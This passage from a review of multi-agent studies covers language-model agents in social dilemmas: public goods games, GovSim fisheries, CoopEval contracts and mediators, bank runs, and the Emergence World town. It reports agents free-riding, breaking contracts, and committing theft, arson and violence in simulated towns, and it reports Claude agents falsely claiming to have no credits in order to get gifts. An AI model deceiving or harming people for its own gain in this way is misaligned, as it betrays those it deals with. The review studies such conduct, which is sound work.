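| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
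| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning often leads models to free-ride. The o1 models fit this conclusion, and one o1-mini agent wrote that, without sanctions, "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". But o3-mini contributed more on average with each increase in reasoning effort, and at medium effort it always joined the sanctioning group. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

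At high reasoning effort, o3-mini's agents earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. For each token spent on punishment, the punisher and the punished agent together lose four tokens, so a group that punishes often can lose everything it gains from cooperation.

People who played a similar game contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and by the final rounds 93 per cent had chosen the sanctioning group. They punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. GPT-4o's agents almost never punished, yet none of them free-rode. The threat of punishment may have deterred them even though it was rarely used, as with the fine in the coin game, or they may have been inclined both to join the sanctioning group and to contribute. Assigning agents to the two groups at random would show how much the power to punish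 adds to contributions.

### Selfishness, forecasting or negotiation

A selfish villager does better if the fish last, so selfishness explains emptying the lake in the first month less well than it explains free-riding in a public goods game. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor forecasting of how the group's catches would affect the lake, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) adopts the same explanation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) likewise treats the overuse of a shared energy reserve as a self-defeating failure of coordination.

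GPT-4o-mini is the clearest example in Curvo and colleagues' results. Its five villagers emptied the lake in the first month, each catching exactly 20 tons. They seem to have divided the fish equally without accounting for regrowth, since a villager trying to outdo the others would have asked for more. With the hint, the same model caught the full 120 tons.

Piatti and colleagues also gave the models short tests of the skills the game requires. The test in which a model had to choose a sustainable catch on its own best predicted survival time, accounting for 92 per cent of the variation between models. Even the best models chose correctly no more than 30 per cent of the time. These correlations fit the forecasting explanation but don't prove it, because a more capable model is likely to be better at both forecasting and negotiation.

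Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house where residents must remove rubbish at some personal sacrifice, and they describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent. Of 11 models tested in both, 3 survived every run in the fishery and 8 did so in the house. Inability to do the arithmetic cannot explain that difference. The researchers suggest that models may work harder to avoid losses, or may have learned from human writing that housemates share chores. The residents also discussed taking turns, which the villagers never did.

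Negotiation matters once a lake has survived its first harvest. Curvo and colleagues placed one GPT-4o-mini villager among four running on DeepSeek-V3. It overfished in the first month but then accepted a limit of 10 tons in the discussion, and the lake lasted the year in every run. With three GPT-4o-mini villagers and two DeepSeek villagers, the lake collapsed after one month. One GPT-4o-mini villager among four GPT-4-turbo villagers caused a collapse within about four months, so the lake's survival also depended on how much the others cut their catches to compensate.

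Changing one condition at a time would help separate these causes. If villagers still emptied the lake after the prompt told them to maximise the whole village's catch, selfishness could not be the reason. Unlike the hint, a calculator that showed next month's stock for any total catch would correct poor forecasting without suggesting a target. Holding the first discussion before the first harvest would show how many of the 30 immediate collapses an agreement could have prevented. *Theory of Scene* (2026) sets up the opposite test by removing both the discussion and the hint, so agents have to find a sustainable catch on their own.

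### Agents that give up their own advantage

The villagers may not have been selfish, despite their instructions. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) studied how models weigh their own interests against the group's when the prompt lets them decide the balance. They placed 225 agents in a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50. An agent's utility peaks at 1 when its block is half full. It falls as the block empties or fills beyond that point, but half as fast when the block fills. The best outcome for the group is 25 agents in every block.

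If an agent moves from a block with 20 residents to one with 29, its own utility rises from 0.8 to 0.9, but the total utility of the two blocks falls by 1.24, mainly because the block it left is now emptier. A move in the other direction would lower the agent's own utility but help the group.

Without communication, about 54 per cent of the moves by Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents and 52 per cent of those by DeepSeek-R1's helped the group without benefiting the agent that moved. Both groups reached the best possible distribution. None of the moves by o3-mini's agents helped the group in this way, and 54.5 per cent harmed it, usually for the agent's own gain. Their total utility ended at 86 per cent of the maximum.

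A public message board, where agents could post anonymously and like one another's messages, raised this figure for o1-mini from 86 to 93 per cent but barely changed it for o3-mini. Qwen2.5-7B's agents made both altruistic and selfish moves more often with the board.

These results weaken the claim that reasoning makes models selfish, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 are also reasoning models. The o1 and o3-mini models tended towards self-interest in both this study and the public goods game, which suggests that something in OpenAI's training is responsible. But Li and colleagues told every agent to consider both its own utility and the group's. The agents were therefore not self-interested by the definition used here, and they may have made sacrifices because they were following instructions. A stricter test would use the same city but tell agents to count only their own utility. If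 Gemini's agents still made sacrifices, instructions alone would not be enough to make them selfish.

Rehm's villagers did protect themselves when a vote threatened them. They often wrote laws that expelled whoever met some condition, and a preview then showed whom the law would expel. In seven of the eight models, villagers were less likely to vote for a law they had written if it would expel them than if it would expel someone else. Qwen 3.5 122B villagers voted for their own law 85 per cent of the time when it would expel someone else, and 3 per cent of the time when it would expel them.

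This self-interest depended heavily on the prompt. When Rehm varied a short note added to the ballot but kept the law and the state of the lake the same, agents' support for their own removal ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Notes about duty to the community raised agents' willingness to leave far more than their willingness to expel someone else.

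## Four ways to make cooperation pay: CoopEval

GovSim's villagers usually agreed on a limit, but there was no penalty for breaking it. Tewolde and colleagues tested four arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players: repeated play with the same partner, a record of past behaviour, a mediator that acts for the players, and binding contracts. Earlier studies had mostly tested one arrangement at a time. Tewolde and colleagues had the same language models play under all four, which allows a direct comparison.

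### Four games and six models

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The second is a public goods game in which three players each hold one coin and the multiplier is 1.5, so everyone ends with 1.5 coins if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players receive that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. If both name 5, they get 5 points each, but a player who names 4 against a 5 gets 6. Likewise, 3 is the best reply to 4, and 2 is the best reply to 3, so players who reason this through both name 2 and get 2 points each.

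In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 points if the investor invests and the partner shares, and 4 if neither does. If the investor invests but the partner keeps the returns, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. An investor who expects the partner to share does best by investing, so only the partner is tempted to cheat.

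The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the weaker GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Models were prompted to maximise their own points, with the moves labelled A0, A1 and so on. They gave a probability for each move, and the program drew the actual move from those probabilities. Every combination of models played every game three times under each arrangement, except in the reputation games, where partners changed every round. The models made over 50,000 decisions in total. Three repetitions are weak evidence about any single pairing, so the averages are more reliable.

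### Records, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues call an arrangement a cooperation mechanism only if players can still make every move in the original game and no points come from outside the game. They exclude free conversation because defecting remains the better move whatever the players have promised.

Under repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and they see what everyone did in the last three. Under reputation, players get new partners each round. In the simpler version, they see their partners' recent games. In the fuller version, they also see the recent games of those partners' earlier partners, and so on.

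A mediator moves for the players who delegate to it, following a fixed plan that depends on how many delegate. A contract sets a payment for each move, which the player who makes that move either gives to the other players or receives from them, in equal shares. Each agent proposes one mediator or contract, then approves as many proposals as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and the program breaks ties at random. Each agent then decides whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if everybody signs.

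Suppose the contract worked out earlier for learning agents required anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma to give the other player 2 points instead of 1.5. A lone defector would then get 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator would get 0 + 2 = 2. The table shows one player's payoff.

| Own move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
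| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 1 | 1 |

With the contract, cooperating is better by one point in both columns.

Now replace the contract with a mediator that cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone.

| Own move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
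| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns one point more if the partner delegates too. If the mediator also cooperated for a lone delegator, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and a partner could earn 3 points by defecting.

Besides the folk theorem for repeated games described earlier, Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts can also support full cooperation in equilibrium. The fuller reputation system can too, if another round is likely enough.

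Reputation needs the longer histories because a record of defection is ambiguous. A player may have defected to exploit a cooperative partner or to punish a dishonest one, and only the partner's own record shows which. If players cannot tell the difference, they may punish someone for punishing a cheat. For the simpler system, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which cooperation may depend on threats that players would not want to carry out. This result also applies to the experiments with repetition and reputation, because all their histories go back only three rounds.

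Universal defection remains an equilibrium under the other mechanisms, as it does under repetition. A player gains nothing by signing a contract it expects the others to refuse, or by delegating when it expects its partner to defect.

### From 7 to 80 per cent

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Zero is the payoff when everybody defects, and 100 per cent is the payoff when everybody cooperates fully.

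| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller histories | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, simpler histories | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

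Without a mechanism, most of the cooperation came from GPT-4o, the oldest model, which cooperated about half the time outside the public goods game. Contracts ranked first overall, but they beat mediation by a wide margin only in the public goods game. In the trust game, repetition did better than either.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. GPT-5.2 classified the reasons they gave under the mechanisms, and the most common were maximising their own payoff and choosing an equilibrium strategy. The low scores without a mechanism are stronger evidence of self-interest, because a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

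### Selection among the models

People who use AI agents may replace a model that earns little with one that earns more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with a procedure called replicator dynamics. Each model starts with a sixth of the population. At every step, the program calculates how well each model would score against the current population, then adjusts the shares:

new share ∝ old share × e^(0.1 × average payoff)

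The program rescales the shares to add up to 1 and repeats the step 1,000 times. If one model scores one point more than another, its share grows by about 10.5 per cent relative to the other's at each step, so even small advantages add up.

Without a mechanism, selection removes the cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o averaged 0.72 points and Claude 1.28, largely because other models exploited GPT-4o's cooperation. At those scores, GPT-4o's share falls by about 5 per cent per step relative to Claude's. Once the cooperators are gone, the defectors play only each other and earn 1 point each. Across the four games, the achieved gain fell from 7 to 2 per cent.

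A good mechanism reverses this pressure, because models that cooperate through it earn more. With mediation in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o averaged 1.31 points, while Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged between 1.94 and 2.08. As the models that used the mediator badly became less common, the rest met more partners that also delegated. The achieved gain rose to about 99 per cent with repetition and almost exactly 100 per cent with mediation and with contracts. The researchers could not run this test on reputation, because partners changed every round, leaving no fixed pairings to score.

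Selection can also remove a model that does well only because others make mistakes. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-best score in the mixed population but the second-worst after selection.

These figures describe a population in which the shares of six models changed but the models themselves did not learn. A near-perfect score requires only that some of the six cooperate well with one another and outperform the rest. A model trained to exploit a mechanism might do better than any of them. The starting mix could also matter, since a cooperative model has nothing to gain if all the others defect.

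### Why the mechanisms differed

Under a good contract, an agent can choose its move without predicting anybody else's. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. Voting also protected agents from bad proposals, because the group needed only one good contract. With a few exceptions, at least one proposal won everybody's approval in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, and agents then signed the winning contract even more often.

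Mediation leaves more room for error, because each agent still has to delegate. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't, even when the mediator was well designed. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best move but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". With three players, it is more likely that one will spoil the plan, which probably helps explain the large gap between mediation and contracts in the public goods game.

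Repetition depends on agents cooperating from the start, but GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Under the reputation mechanism, the models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history, so a good reputation brought little reward. Against an agent that had just defected, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

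With the simpler reputation system, raising the chance of another round from 70 to 90 per cent lowered the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 1.54 to 1.32, although in theory it should encourage cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models handle long histories badly, which might also explain why the fuller records did worse. But the gap between the two reputation systems was small compared with the variation in results, and it reversed in a test where records went back only two rounds.

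### What contracts and mediators need

In CoopEval, the program has access to every move, transfers points without cost and always follows the rules. Outside a simulation, a contract requires actions that somebody can verify, payoffs that one party can transfer to another, and someone to enforce it. Mediation does not require transfers, but players must trust the mediator to follow its published plan. Tewolde and colleagues point out that transfers cannot compensate for some losses, because an item may be worth much more to its owner than to anyone else. They also warn that agents could use the same mechanisms to collude at outsiders' expense.

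Agents often break contracts that nobody enforces. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks, while prices changed and some food spoiled or went missing. Depending on the model and setting, agents broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes, even with cooperative partners. Direct instructions or institutional incentives against breaking it reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the agents also earned much less.

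The form of a contract also matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two players cross a board of red and blue squares. Players had to pay a matching chip for every coloured square, but each had only red or only blue chips, so they could promise to pay for each other's later moves. On average, agents broke 32 per cent of these promises when payment was due. Contracts that the program carried out automatically raised the players' joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

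A looser contract, where a judge model decided from the players' conversation what they had agreed, could be worse than none. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 46 per cent of games with looser contracts, 61 per cent without contracts and 79 per cent with automatic ones. Agents with the looser contracts made fewer deals later in the game, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed.

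Automatically enforced contracts can still be unfair. Wyse and colleagues also let players make contracts to transfer points once they reached the goal. On boards where only one player needed help, 39 per cent of these contracts gave points to only one side.

Contracts also help only if their benefits outweigh the effort of making them. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a market in which 18 selfish agents traded three goods. Each agent could produce only one good and benefited only from consuming the other two, and a trader could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, honest agents earned an average of 1,556 points with mediation, 1,209 with conversation alone, 1,130 with contracts, 1,105 with a public reputation score, and 685 with costly punishment.

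Agents completed 2,717 trades when they had contracts and 12,563 when they could only talk. They rejected many contracts or let them expire. In 21 per cent of the 3,330 contracts that came due, one party broke the agreement, even though it lost 6 points for doing so. Some of the breaches may have come from programs that the researchers added partway through the run to cheat at every opportunity. Mediation, by contrast, was free and took a single action.

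Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, with one model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Their traders also met repeatedly and remembered how each partner had behaved, so the conversation-only version already included much of what CoopEval tests as repetition. This left less for contracts to add.

### Commitments that weaken the bank

Making a contract in the prisoner's dilemma is free, and nobody pays if both players cooperate. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested promises that can burden the institution they are meant to save.

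In their main example, 15 depositors each have about one unit in a bank and decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw it. A depositor who stays to the end gets 1.114 units if the bank survives, and one who withdraws gets 1. Nobody gains by leaving while the others stay, so the danger is that depositors will withdraw out of fear that others will, rather than out of greed. GovSim's villagers faced the same danger when they expected the lake to be emptied.

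The bank holds 1.125 units in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which are worth 1.131 per unit at maturity but only 0.85 if it sells them early. Once the cash runs out, the bank must sell about 1.18 units of assets to pay a depositor one unit, and those assets would have been worth 1.33 at maturity. It no longer owes that depositor 1.114, so each unit withdrawn leaves it about 0.22 worse off. After 8.48 units of withdrawals, it can no longer pay everyone who stayed.

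The study has two other settings. In one, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets mature later. In the other, 15 backers decide whether to pledge money to a project that needs 14 pledges. The study tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and each episode used one model for every role.

Fu and colleagues compared three kinds of commitment against a baseline with no mechanism. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder offers participants money to commit. In the second, the same party asks for the same commitment without payment. In the third, participants form their own coalition. The program enforces every commitment, though participants can leave unpaid commitments after giving notice. The table shows social welfare on a scale from the worst possible total to the best, and the number of successful episodes out of 35.

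| Setting | No mechanism | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 21.5% (8) | 50.7% (19) | 61.5% (25) | 73.7% (26) |
| Loan renewal | 16.8% (6) | 51.4% (18) | 62.7% (22) | 55.5% (20) |
| Crowdfunding | 79.2% (27) | 81.9% (34) | 87.6% (30) | 92.1% (30) |

Every mechanism raised average welfare in every setting, but paid commitments never raised it the most. They launched more crowdfunding projects than the alternatives, but the launches came later on average, and the pledged money earned no interest in the meantime.

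Payment is a problem because the bank has little surplus. At the start, its assets at maturity exceed what it owes by about 1.46 units. Promised payments count as debts, so promising 0.10 units to each of the 15 depositors would make the bank insolvent before anyone withdrew. The bank therefore has to make small offers or leave some depositors out. By the end of bank runs, depositors had committed 8.9 units on average with payment, 10.2 with unpaid agreements and 11.9 with coalitions.

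This is consistent with the success of contracts in CoopEval, because a penalty for defecting costs nothing when everyone complies, whereas a reward for staying costs the most when everyone accepts it. A designer who has to use rewards needs a source of money that the rewards do not put at risk.

Episodes also succeeded more often when participants committed more of the funds early. The success rate was 82 per cent when they committed more than 45 per cent within three rounds, and 37 per cent when they committed 10 per cent or less. Early commitments may reassure the others, and some uncommitted agents said this was why they stayed. But models inclined to stay may also commit sooner, so the correlation does not prove that early commitments caused the success.

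The failure rates don't predict how often real banks would fail, because Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which a bank run was likely but avoidable. Even when they made the conditions easier, though, 17 of 20 bank simulations ended in failure. The mechanisms also gave agents information they otherwise lacked, such as how much others had committed, so some of the improvement may come from better information rather than from binding promises.

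The best mechanism also depended on the model. Coalitions saved Claude Sonnet 5's bank in all five episodes, while paid commitments never did. With GPT-5.6 Terra, coalitions never saved the bank, while paid commitments saved it in two of five episodes. Five episodes per combination are too few for small differences to mean much, but a designer who tested only one of these models could easily have chosen the wrong mechanism for the other.

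## A town that makes its own laws: Emergence World

In CoopEval and the bank-run experiments, a program enforced all of the agents' commitments. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, gave language-model agents a town hall where they could write their own laws, but did not enforce the town's basic prohibitions. The researchers, who work for the company Emergence AI, report on five such towns that ran for 15 days each. One ended with all its residents alive and no crime, while another died out within four days.

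Towns of language-model agents go back to Smallville, which researchers at Stanford built in 2023. Its 25 agents planned their days, remembered events and formed relationships over about two simulated days, but they did not make laws. In 2024, the company Altera ran Project Sid, which placed up to about 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, where they took up different occupations and spread a religion. In its taxation experiment, a constitution required a smaller group to put a fifth of their goods into a common chest. Some agents campaigned for or against the tax, the group voted on amendments, and members then changed how much they contributed. Project Sid's runs lasted about four hours, and each project used models from a single company. Emergence World runs for much longer and can mix models from rival companies in one town.

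### Energy, credits and crime

Each town has ten residents and more than 40 places, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Agents act through more than 120 tools, including tools for walking, sending messages, writing blog posts and starting fires. Many tools work only in certain places. For example, an agent has to go to the town hall to vote. Agents keep a record of events, a diary and notes on their relationships, and they receive real news and New York's weather.

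An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. To recharge, it has to go home and spend compute credits, the town's money. Each agent starts with three credits. To earn more, agents regularly present their recent achievements, and the others vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give each other credits or steal up to 10 at a time. An agent can otherwise die only if the town votes to remove it, so punches cannot kill.

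Akkil and colleagues list theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding as forbidden, but none of the five articles in the town's original constitution mentions these acts. The bans on violence, theft and arson appear in the agents' prompts and tool descriptions. The published prompts contain no ban on deception or hoarding, and elsewhere in the paper Akkil and colleagues class deception as conduct that breaks no explicit rule.

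Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied the released prompts and logs to rebuild the town with enforcement. They found that agents in the original town could report a crime at the police station, but the report had no effect. The only possible punishments were those the residents voted for.

A law passes when 70 per cent of all agents support it. The proposer counts as a supporter, so a proposal needs six votes from the other nine agents. An AI administrator, which is not a resident, then carries out the decision. It can amend the constitution, add a tool, or create or remove an agent. The agents vote on each law directly, unlike the workers in the LLM Economist, who elected a planner.

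Each resident has a role, and several roles invite conflict. The conflict mediator, Anchor, has instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The intelligence specialist, Blackbox, is told to take what it can, and the resource strategist, Flora, is allowed to destabilise rivals. The arson tool's description reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model that commits a crime may therefore be ignoring a ban or playing its assigned role.

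### Five towns from the same start

All five towns had the same roles, rules and starting resources. In each of four towns, a different model ran all ten agents, and the fifth town mixed the four models. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models instead of each company's best. The table's crime counts for the Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini towns come from *Emergence World*, a post on Emergence AI's website, because the paper shows them only as curves.

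| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | New constitutional articles | Gini of credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 55–85% in favour | 12 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | Most votes of all, close to 55% in favour | 15 | 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (died out within 4 days) | 183 | Few proposals, most votes in favour | 0 | – |
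| GPT-5-mini | 0 (died out within 7 days) | 2 | None | 0 | – |

For the mixed town, the company's post gives 352 crimes instead of 237. The two figures may rest on different definitions of a crime.

In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor hit back immediately. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and then stole its credits. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. The Gemini agents had long philosophical exchanges and built elaborate shared stories that had no basis in events in the town. Their crimes continued to the end. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful, but they did little to stay alive and never voted on proposals.

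Everyone started with the same number of credits, so inequality grew in every town that survived. The mixed town's Gini coefficient of 0.59 covers only its three survivors. The maximum for three agents is 0.67, and 0.59 means the richest held about nine-tenths of the credits. On the equality scale Zheng and colleagues used, which corrects for group size, the Claude town scores 0.47, the Gemini town 0.43 and the mixed town 0.12.

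Shaastra's magazine feature *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) sums up the five results: "The result each time was chaos." That does not fit the Claude town, which Fortune (2026) describes as a largely stable democratic society. Whether the town was democratic depends on what the votes meant.

### Ninety-eight per cent in favour

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive residents, a rule that public research claims must be testable, and a system of reputation scores. By the second day, they had approved every proposal. Akkil and colleagues regard 55 to 85 per cent of votes in favour as healthy. In this town the figure was 98 per cent, which Emergence AI says suggests that the agents were rubber-stamping proposals.

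The voting procedure could be part of the reason. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 per proposal, which fits a rule that a law passes automatically at the sixth vote in favour. Up to three agents may therefore have had no chance to vote on a given law.

But this would not hide much opposition. If six agents supported a law, three opposed it and they voted in random order, an average of 2.6 opponents would vote before the sixth supporter did, and about 70 per cent of the votes would be in favour. In the Claude town, only about seven of the 332 votes were against. The agents therefore did agree, unless opponents tended not to vote.

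The Gemini agents disagreed far more than the ten Claude agents, although each group was made up of copies of one model, so being copies may not be enough to explain why the Claude agents agreed. The prompt gave agents a reason to get laws passed, because an accepted proposal restored Influence, one of four needs they had to keep up. It also told them not to vote for everything, an instruction the Claude agents seem to have largely ignored.

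There is no evidence that the laws prevented crime. The Claude town had no crime from the first day, so its laws could not have reduced it. Akkil and colleagues count the articles that agents added to the constitution, but not whether agents obeyed them. Some of the laws came fairly directly from the prompts. Flora, whose role description calls for taxes and an economy "where doing nothing is expensive", proposed the tax on inactivity. Running the same agents without a town hall would show whether their laws made any difference.

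The other towns provide a little evidence on corruption. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to trade favours or credits for votes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two such deals, and in one the recipient returned the credits. They found no completed bribes. Selling votes requires an agent to keep its promise after it has what it wants, and no rule in these towns made such promises binding.

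### Do neighbours change an agent?

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it, an effect they call normative drift. If they are right, a company that tests its model alone cannot know how the model will behave among other models. As evidence, they compare each model's own town with the mixed town. The percentages are the share of the agents' actions that were crimes.

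| Model | Own town | Mixed town | Roles in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | Conflict mediator, resource strategist, behaviour analyst |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | Scientist, capability architect, intelligence specialist |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | Explorer, innovation leader |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | Risk researcher, community anchor |

The 0.04 per cent for Claude comes from three acts by one agent, Kade, in a single episode. On the tenth day, after Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and twice burned the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade targeted only the agent that had attacked it, which looks more like retaliation than a new standard of behaviour. Emergence AI suggests instead that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

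Chance could also explain the difference. Kade took 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town without committing a crime. In the mixed town, it committed three crimes in 4,122 actions. At that rate, it would have committed 1.3 crimes on average in the all-Claude town, and none about a quarter of the time.

The tenfold drop for Grok is larger, but the agents' roles changed along with their neighbours. The 4.6 per cent figure covers all ten roles, including Anchor and Flora, while none of the three Grok agents in the mixed town had either of those two roles. Roles can matter a great deal, since Anchor committed most of the crimes when Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town and ran every agent on the same Grok model. But the role does not determine everything, because Anchor committed only three crimes in the mixed town, where it ran on Gemini.

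The model clearly matters too. As a risk researcher, Kade committed crimes in 3.6 per cent of its actions when it ran on Grok and in 0.07 per cent when it ran on Claude in the mixed town. To isolate the effect of neighbours, researchers would have to keep the model and role the same and change only the other nine agents. Akkil and colleagues report that comparison only for Kade on Claude.

They also describe the neighbours inconsistently. They attribute the drop in Grok's crimes to a peaceful majority around it, but when they praise the Claude agents' conduct, they say the same town had a high-violation majority. In fact, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes, and the other eight agents committed the remaining 21. An explanation is hard to refute if it allows the same neighbours to make one model better and another worse.

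Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues think could be a sign of growing restraint. The company's post gives a simpler explanation, which is that the count stopped rising when seven of the ten agents died.

### Was it self-interest?

The agents in Emergence World had goals beyond their own payoff. They were prompted to explore, thrive and find fulfilment, and to do what they believed was best for themselves, the community, the city and the universe. Their roles gave them further aims. The threat of death was an agent's main reason to put itself first.

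Most of the crime made little sense as a way to survive. Punching a neighbour or burning a building brought in no credits, which pay for energy, and only 24 of the 237 crimes in the mixed town were thefts. The town's ledger confirms at least one theft of 5 credits, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues' conclusion from the logs that crime brought the offender nothing of value is too strong for theft.

The agents may still have thought that violence would benefit them. Their prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore Influence, although it also described physical violence as criminal. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Influence had no effect in the original town, so an agent would have gained nothing by restoring it. An agent could also have restored Influence lawfully by writing a good blog post or hugging someone.

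Crime also does not explain why two towns died out. The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged roughly 45 crimes a day, yet every Grok agent died and every Gemini agent survived. All the GPT-5-mini agents died in a town with two crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that the deaths appeared to come from lack of energy, and that agents died while still holding credits they could have used to recharge.

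Theft may have contributed by leaving some victims unable to pay for energy. But an agent that dies with credits it could have spent on energy has failed to act in its own interest. GovSim's villagers failed in a similar way when they emptied a lake that would have fed them all year.

The clearest signs of self-interest come from the peaceful Claude town. Agents there told their neighbours that they had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent them one, while the ledger showed that they still had credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such claims, compared with 7 in the mixed town, 4 in the Grok town and 3 in the Gemini town. The difference is inflated because a lie told to five neighbours counts five times, and because the Claude town had ten agents active for the whole run. Still, these agents lied for personal gain. The town's written rules did not forbid this, and the agents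 never used the tools classed as criminal under those rules.

Other behaviour went against self-interest. Emergence AI reports that Mira, after relationships and government had broken down, cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". One such vote is weak evidence about language models in general, especially since changing a short note on the ballot made Rehm's villagers far more or less willing to vote themselves out.

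### One run or several

Accounts differ on how many times the towns ran. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each set-up several times and present one representative run of each. They say the numbers varied between runs but the general outcome did not. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe the study as five runs, one per model. The logs that Akkil and colleagues list for release cover only the representative runs, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether the other runs ended the same way. Akkil and colleagues say their results do not support a ranking of the models.

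In a larger study, *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, where 100 agents worked, shopped and ran businesses. They analysed 91 runs, most lasting two simulated weeks, and accounted for every rupee. The town had no government, so the study cannot test Emergence World's findings on laws.

Results from Regmi and colleagues support the claim that the choice of model matters. When they replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b in nine matched pairs of runs, median wealth fell by 23 per cent, and failures of economic actions, such as buying food, more than doubled. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, although a small effect could easily go undetected in six pairs of runs.

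The agents were also poor at pursuing their own interests. When 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, because 50 per cent more businesses made sales and each earned about three times as much. Owners changed only 0.3 per cent of their menu prices, though a profit-seeking owner would at least have tried charging more. Total wages stayed almost the same, so the workers' share of revenue fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Regmi and colleagues caution that the agents rarely used the price-setting tool and that the menu design made prices slow to change.

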